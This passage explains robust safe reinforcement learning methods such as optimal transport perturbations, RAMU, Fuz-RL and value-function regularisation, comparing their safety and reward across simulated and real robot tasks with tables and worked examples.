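### The worst nearby next state

Queeney and colleagues' later method, optimal transport perturbations (OTP), looks for the worst change instead of sampling changes at random. Its uncertainty set contains every transition model close enough to the nominal one, as measured by optimal transport cost. If two probability distributions are heaps of sand, this cost is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes such sets as a geometric way to decide which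 changes in the dynamics count as plausible.

Let $\hat p$ be the nominal distribution of next states, $p$ an alternative, and $d(\hat s',s')$ the cost of moving a unit of probability from $\hat s'$ to $s'$. The uncertainty set at one state and action is

$$\mathcal{U}(s,a)=\left\{p:\;\min_{\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(\hat s',s')\sim\nu}\left[d(\hat s',s')\right]\le\epsilon\right\}$$

where $\nu$ is a plan for moving the probability of $\hat p$ to form $p$, and $\epsilon$ is the radius of the set.

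Other measures of closeness work poorly when the simulator is deterministic. Suppose the nominal model always leads to a tilt of 3 degrees and the real robot always reaches 3.1. The KL divergence that RAPO uses to limit its weights would be infinite, because the nominal model gives 3.1 degrees no probability. Total variation distance would be 1, the same as for a real robot that always falls over. The optimal transport cost is 0.1 if the moving cost is distance in degrees.

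Queeney and colleagues prove that the search over distributions reduces to a search for a function $g$ that shifts recorded next states:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\left[V(s')\right]=\min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\left[V(g(\hat s'))\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\left[d(\hat s',g(\hat s'))\right]\le\epsilon$$

The right-hand side needs only samples from the nominal environment, which ordinary rollouts provide. A matching result holds for safety costs, with a maximum instead of the minimum.

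The proof treats the worst transport plan as a function that sends each next state to a single new one. With deterministic dynamics, this can underestimate the worst-case expected cost. Suppose the nominal next state is always upright, any tilt of at least 1 degree has a cost of 1, and the average shift may be at most 0.5 degrees. The worst distribution moves half the probability to 1 degree, for an expected cost of 0.5. A function can only move the single upright state by at most 0.5 degrees, so the cost stays at zero. This problem doesn't arise when the next states vary continuously at random, because a function can then move half of them and leave the rest.

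### The perturbation network

In practice, a small neural network $\delta$ chooses the shifts. It receives the state, the action and the recorded next state, and outputs a percentage change for every coordinate:

$$g(s,a,\hat s')=s+(\hat s'-s)\left(1+\delta(s,a,\hat s')\right)$$

All operations apply to each coordinate separately, so this is RAMU's formula with a learned change instead of a random one. One network learns to lower the estimated reward value and another to raise the estimated cost. Both train alongside the value networks, on the same batches of stored data.

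The designer sets the typical size of a change and a cap, which were 2 and 4 per cent in the experiments. The typical size limits the average squared change over all the stored data, whereas the theorem limits the change for each state and action. The network can therefore change every coordinate by the full 4 per cent on a quarter of the transitions and leave the rest unchanged. This lets it concentrate on the transitions where a small error matters most, which partly makes up for the fact that a function cannot split a single next state into several.

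When a state has many coordinates, OTP's 2 per cent changes can lower the value more than RAMU's random changes, which average 10 per cent. Random changes to different coordinates tend to cancel, whereas a network that has learned the value function can make every change harmful. Suppose a state has 50 coordinates, and shrinking the recorded change in any one of them by 1 per cent lowers the value by 0.01. OTP lowers the value by 50 × 0.02 = 1, while RAMU's average over five random samples lowers it by about 0.44. With a single coordinate, OTP lowers it by 0.02 and RAMU by about 0.06.

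### Seven methods on five tasks

Queeney and colleagues tested OTP on the same five simulated tasks as RAMU: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged and a four-legged robot each walk and run. All methods used the same underlying safe learning algorithm and trained for a million steps per run, with five runs per task. A rollout lasted 1,000 steps, and a policy stayed within its safety budget if no more than 100 of them were unsafe. A step was unsafe if the cart left a permitted range, a joint of the two-legged robot moved too fast, or a joint of the four-legged robot bent too far.

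The tests then changed one parameter per machine. The pole's length varied by up to 25 per cent either way, the two-legged robot's torso ranged from a third to five thirds of its nominal length, and the density of the four-legged robot's torso varied by up to 50 per cent. Domain randomisation used the middle half of each test range for training. A second version varied the wrong parameter during training, either the pole's mass or the ground friction. The comparison also included the milder and stronger versions of the action-replacing adversary described earlier. The table gives average rewards and costs relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

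| Method | Tests within safety budget | Reward | Cost | Extra requirement during rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | Adjustable simulator |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | Adjustable simulator |
| Adversary on 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | Adversary |
| Adversary on 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | Adversary |
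| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 | None |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | None |

The wrong-parameter test is the clearest evidence against relying on a range table. Domain randomisation had the highest reward when it varied the parameter that later changed. When it varied a different parameter, safety was barely better than with no robust training, and on the cart-pole task its policies broke the safety budget in more tests than standard policies did. Even with the right parameter, it was less safe than OTP. Domain randomisation trains for average performance, and on both running tasks its policies did not reliably stay within budget outside the training range.

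Overall, OTP matched the safety of the stronger adversary and the reward of the weaker one. But the adversary at 10 per cent did best on the two four-legged tasks, where its policies had almost no unsafe steps, while OTP was safer on the other three. In most cases, OTP lowered the reward in the unmodified environment. Its average gain of 6 per cent therefore came from the changed environments, where the standard policies lost more.

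OTP was significantly safer than every other method except the stronger adversary. RAMU's reward was slightly higher, but not significantly so. These significance tests call for some caution because each method's percentage comes from only 25 trained policies, and a policy's results in neighbouring test environments are closely related.

RAMU's gain came mostly from the virtual transitions. Queeney and Benosman also ran a version that gave all five samples equal weight, and it stayed within budget in 74 per cent of tests. Random scaling alone accounts for 23 of the 29 percentage points by which RAMU improved on the standard method, and pessimism accounts for the other six. A plain average can help because it lowers the estimated value of transitions that end near a sharp drop in the value function. Suppose a robot falls if it tilts more than 3.1 degrees, and its value is 50 up to that angle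 and 0 beyond it. A recorded next state of 3 degrees has a value of 50. A quarter of the virtual tilts between 2.8 and 3.2 degrees exceed 3.1, so the plain average is 37.5. With the Wang transform, the average is about 23.5.

### Safety during training

The methods also differ in how many unsafe events they cause before deployment. On the four-legged tasks, the adversary produced the safest final policies but caused the most unsafe events during training, because its interventions made the robot behave unsafely. OTP caused the fewest during training of the methods compared, since it does not alter the rollouts and its cautious value estimates already guide the policy that collects the data.

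Queeney and colleagues also measured how much of training the policies spent within the cost budget in the nominal environment, using two underlying algorithms. The switching algorithm, used in the main comparison, lowers the cost whenever a batch of data appears to exceed the budget, and otherwise raises the reward. The Lagrangian algorithm subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplying the cost by a weight that it adjusts slowly.

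| Underlying algorithm | Within budget during training | Within budget in tests | Reward in tests | Cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 97% | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Switching with OTP | 98% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Lagrangian | 85% | 62% | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Lagrangian with OTP | 91% | 92% | 1.05 | 0.25 |

OTP's benefit did not depend on the switching algorithm, which makes the main result more convincing. But the version with the safest final policies was over budget for about 90,000 of its million training steps, compared with about 20,000 for the switching version.

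Ordinary exploration can therefore be unsafe even without an adversary. A policy that stays within budget may still spend 100 steps of every rollout in an unsafe state, or 100,000 over all of training. That may be acceptable if the unsafe state is a joint moving too fast, but not if it is a collision with a person. Virtual transitions don't stop the robot from carrying out a dangerous action. Queeney and colleagues leave this problem open and suggest combining OTP with a separate mechanism that corrects unsafe actions.

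### What scaling a recorded change leaves out

Both methods multiply the recorded change, so they cannot move a coordinate that stayed still. If the warehouse robot has one foot planted on dry concrete, the foot's recorded movement is zero, and 120 per cent of zero is still zero. On wet tile the foot would slide backwards, but no virtual transition from this data contains that slide. Scaling still gives the policy practice with some errors in the robot's other joints, because they are moving.

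OTP's uncertainty set has the same gap as its network. Queeney and colleagues define the transport cost by dividing each altered change by the recorded one. Where the recorded change is zero, any movement has infinite cost, so the set excludes it. Their theorem allows other cost functions, so a designer could choose one that permits the slide.

Herremans and colleagues perturb the predictions of their learned model and measure the shift by the ordinary distance between the predicted and shifted states. This can move a coordinate that stood still, but it applies the same radius to coordinates with different units. A radius of 0.1 might allow a joint to shift by 0.1 radians, almost 6 degrees, or a body to gain 0.1 metres per second. Percentages avoid this problem because they scale with each coordinate's own movement.

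Scaling can also produce physically impossible transitions. A cart rolling steadily at 1 m/s covers 2 cm in a fiftieth of a second. If the algorithm shrinks that distance by a fifth, the virtual cart covers only 1.6 cm in the same time, even though its speed remains 1 m/s throughout. Guarding against such cases may reduce the return without making the policy safer.

The designer must still choose how large the changes may be. RAMU's usual size of 10 per cent came from trying four sizes on the two running tasks and comparing the resulting policies in changed environments. Larger changes made the policies safer but lowered their reward. A designer with only one real machine has no changed machines on which to make this comparison.

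The size also does not correspond directly to a range of physical parameters. In the earlier cart example, a real mass of 60 kg instead of 50 reduces each change in speed by 17 per cent. RAMU's random scaling can imitate that reduction, but OTP's cap of 4 per cent rules it out. OTP's formal guarantee covers only models inside its set, and nothing shows that the set includes a robot with a torso a third of the usual length. The good results in such tests are empirical evidence that the policies generalise, but the guarantee does not explain them.

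Like RAPO, both methods alter only one step at a time. Virtual transitions can lower the estimated value of entering a long stumble, but the policy gets no extra training on what to do during one.

### Tests by other groups

The comparison of seven methods used only simulations with deterministic dynamics. James Queeney was the lead author of both methods. Other groups have since tested RAMU.

In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method on a cart-pole and a quadrotor, each of which had to hold a position or follow a path. Each cell in the table gives the average return, then the share of constraint violations, in their tests with changed physical parameters. The baseline is PPO with a Lagrangian safety constraint, and the Fuz-RL column adds their method to that baseline.

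| Task | Baseline | RAMU | Fuz-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, holding position | 87, 27% | 86, 20% | 93, 22% |
| Cart-pole, following a path | 91, 21% | 79, 14% | 112, 22% |
| Quadrotor, holding position | 142, 28% | 120, 17% | 156, 13% |
| Quadrotor, following a path | 203, 58% | 123, 31% | 194, 38% |

RAMU reduced violations on all four tasks, which supports the original claim about safety. But it also lowered the return on all four, by up to 39 per cent, whereas in the original tests it had raised the average return. Wan and colleagues were testing RAMU as a competitor, so they may have put less effort into tuning it.

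RAMU did worse when a sustained disturbance changed the motor commands. On the quadrotor that had to hold its position, its return was 28, compared with the baseline's 58, and it violated the constraints more often. This is consistent with the weakness of scaling. A hovering quadrotor hardly moves from one step to the next, so scaled versions of its recorded changes are nearly identical and don't resemble the effect of a steady push.

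Fuz-RL adds random noise to the next state instead of scaling the change, so it can alter coordinates that did not change. It uses ten noise levels and averages the value over five samples at each. A network then weights the levels, and a formula from fuzzy-set theory combines them. With this formula, the combined effect of two uncertainties can be worse than the sum of their separate effects. Wan and colleagues prove that a suitable version is equivalent to worst-case training.

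Fuz-RL, as described, may not use this ability. Its network produces ten weights that add up to 1, which makes the formula's interaction term zero. Apart from a small numerical adjustment, the formula then reduces to an ordinary weighted average over noise levels. Fuz-RL's good results may therefore come from averaging the value over nearby states, as most of RAMU's gain does. The two methods were about equally safe across 36 comparisons covering three kinds of disturbance. Fuz-RL had fewer violations than RAMU in 53 per cent of them and a higher return in 83 per cent.

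*RobustRLlib*, the library by Chen and colleagues, includes a version of RAMU adapted to PPO and a newer method called SPiDR. SPiDR trains in randomised simulators and adds to the safety cost wherever the simulators predict different next states. It therefore loses RAMU's main advantage of needing only one environment, but its level of caution depends on how much the simulators' predictions differ instead of on a fixed percentage.

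Chen and colleagues tested both on a simulated humanoid that had to walk and a robot arm that had to open a drawer. Policies that performed the task well were not always safe. PPO with domain randomisation opened the drawer as reliably as SPiDR, in 99.6 per cent of episodes, but it never stayed within the safety budget for the arm's joints, whereas SPiDR did in 84 per cent of episodes. On the humanoid, the two policies with the best walking scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

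Chen and colleagues report that only RAMU and SPiDR kept both performance and safety high on both tasks, and that SPiDR did better. RAMU's result is encouraging because it trained only in the unmodified environment, whereas SPiDR and domain randomisation trained in varied ones.

### Robustness as a penalty on the value function

Averaging over nearby states and searching for the worst one both penalise a value function that changes steeply. For a small shift of at most $R$, the worst case is approximately

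$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le R}V(s'+\delta)\approx V(s')-R\,\|\nabla V(s')\|$$

where $\nabla V$ is the slope of the value function in every direction. If the value falls by 3 per unit along one coordinate and by 4 along another, the steepest slope is 5. A shift of 0.1 can then lower the value by about 0.5. The training algorithm could subtract this amount directly, without an adversary or any virtual next states.

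Machine-learning researchers call such a penalty regularisation. For problems with finitely many states, the link to robustness can be exact. Suppose the next-state probabilities are a list $\hat p$, and the opponent can add any list of changes $\Delta$ whose length is at most $\alpha$. Then

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|\le\alpha}\;(\hat p+\Delta)\cdot V=\hat p\cdot V-\alpha\|V\|$$

because the most harmful change points in exactly the opposite direction to $V$. With two states worth 3 and 4, $\|V\|=5$, and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.5.

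This version is more pessimistic than necessary because it allows changes after which the probabilities no longer add up to 1. Raising every reward by the same amount would increase the penalty without changing the choice between actions. Requiring the changes to sum to zero reduces the penalty in the example to about 0.07.

With continuous states, $V$ has infinitely many entries and an algorithm cannot compute its length. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) therefore applies the uncertainty to the parameters of a transition model. When no model is available, it centres a bell-shaped distribution on each recorded next state and treats the distribution's centre and spread as uncertain. The penalty measures how strongly the expected value depends on these parameters. An adversarial version also allows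 larger changes in the parameters that affect the value most. Like RAMU and OTP, the method needs only ordinary transitions from one environment.

They compared six methods on simulated robots, varying four parameters in each task. The table shows the average rank of four of the methods, where 1 is best and 6 is worst.

| Training | Cart-pole swing-up | Two-legged standing | Four-legged walking |
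|---|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.25 |
| Penalty on the network's squared weights | 3.75 | 4.25 | 3.0 |
| Robustness penalty, fixed set | 3.25 | 3.0 | 4.25 |
| Robustness penalty, adversarial set | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

The adversarial version ranked first on all three tasks, though only narrowly on the second, where ordinary training did better when the joint damping varied, with an average return of 607 against 515. The second row shows that generic regularisation is not enough. Penalising large network weights is a common way to make networks generalise, but it takes no account of the environment and made the policy less robust on the standing task.

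Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a more familiar kind of regularisation. It rewards the policy for randomness, measured by the entropy $H(\pi)$, and soft actor-critic is its best-known algorithm. For a single decision, the bonus is equivalent to a game against an opponent:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(a)\right]+\alpha H(\pi)=\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(a)-\alpha\log q(a)\right]$$

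The opponent picks a probability distribution $q$ over actions, and an action's bonus is small where $q$ is large. With two actions and $\alpha=1$, a policy that always picks the same action gets no bonus, because the opponent puts all its probability on that action. A policy that picks between them with a fair coin gets an average bonus of at least 0.69, whatever the opponent does.

This game changes the rewards but not the dynamics. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extended the argument to certain changes in the dynamics, but the designer cannot choose which changes the entropy bonus covers.

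Zhang and colleagues' hardware experiments test this, because their baseline was soft actor-critic. They trained policies for the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, in a simulator with a single set of parameters, then ran each method 50 times on the real robot. In simulation, policies with and without the robustness penalty were both nearly optimal. The real robot could not stand up with soft actor-critic alone, but with the penalty it stood as well as in simulation. In the walking test, it hardly moved its legs without the penalty. With the penalty, it repeatedly bent and moved all four legs and travelled faster, but it still performed much worse than in simulation.
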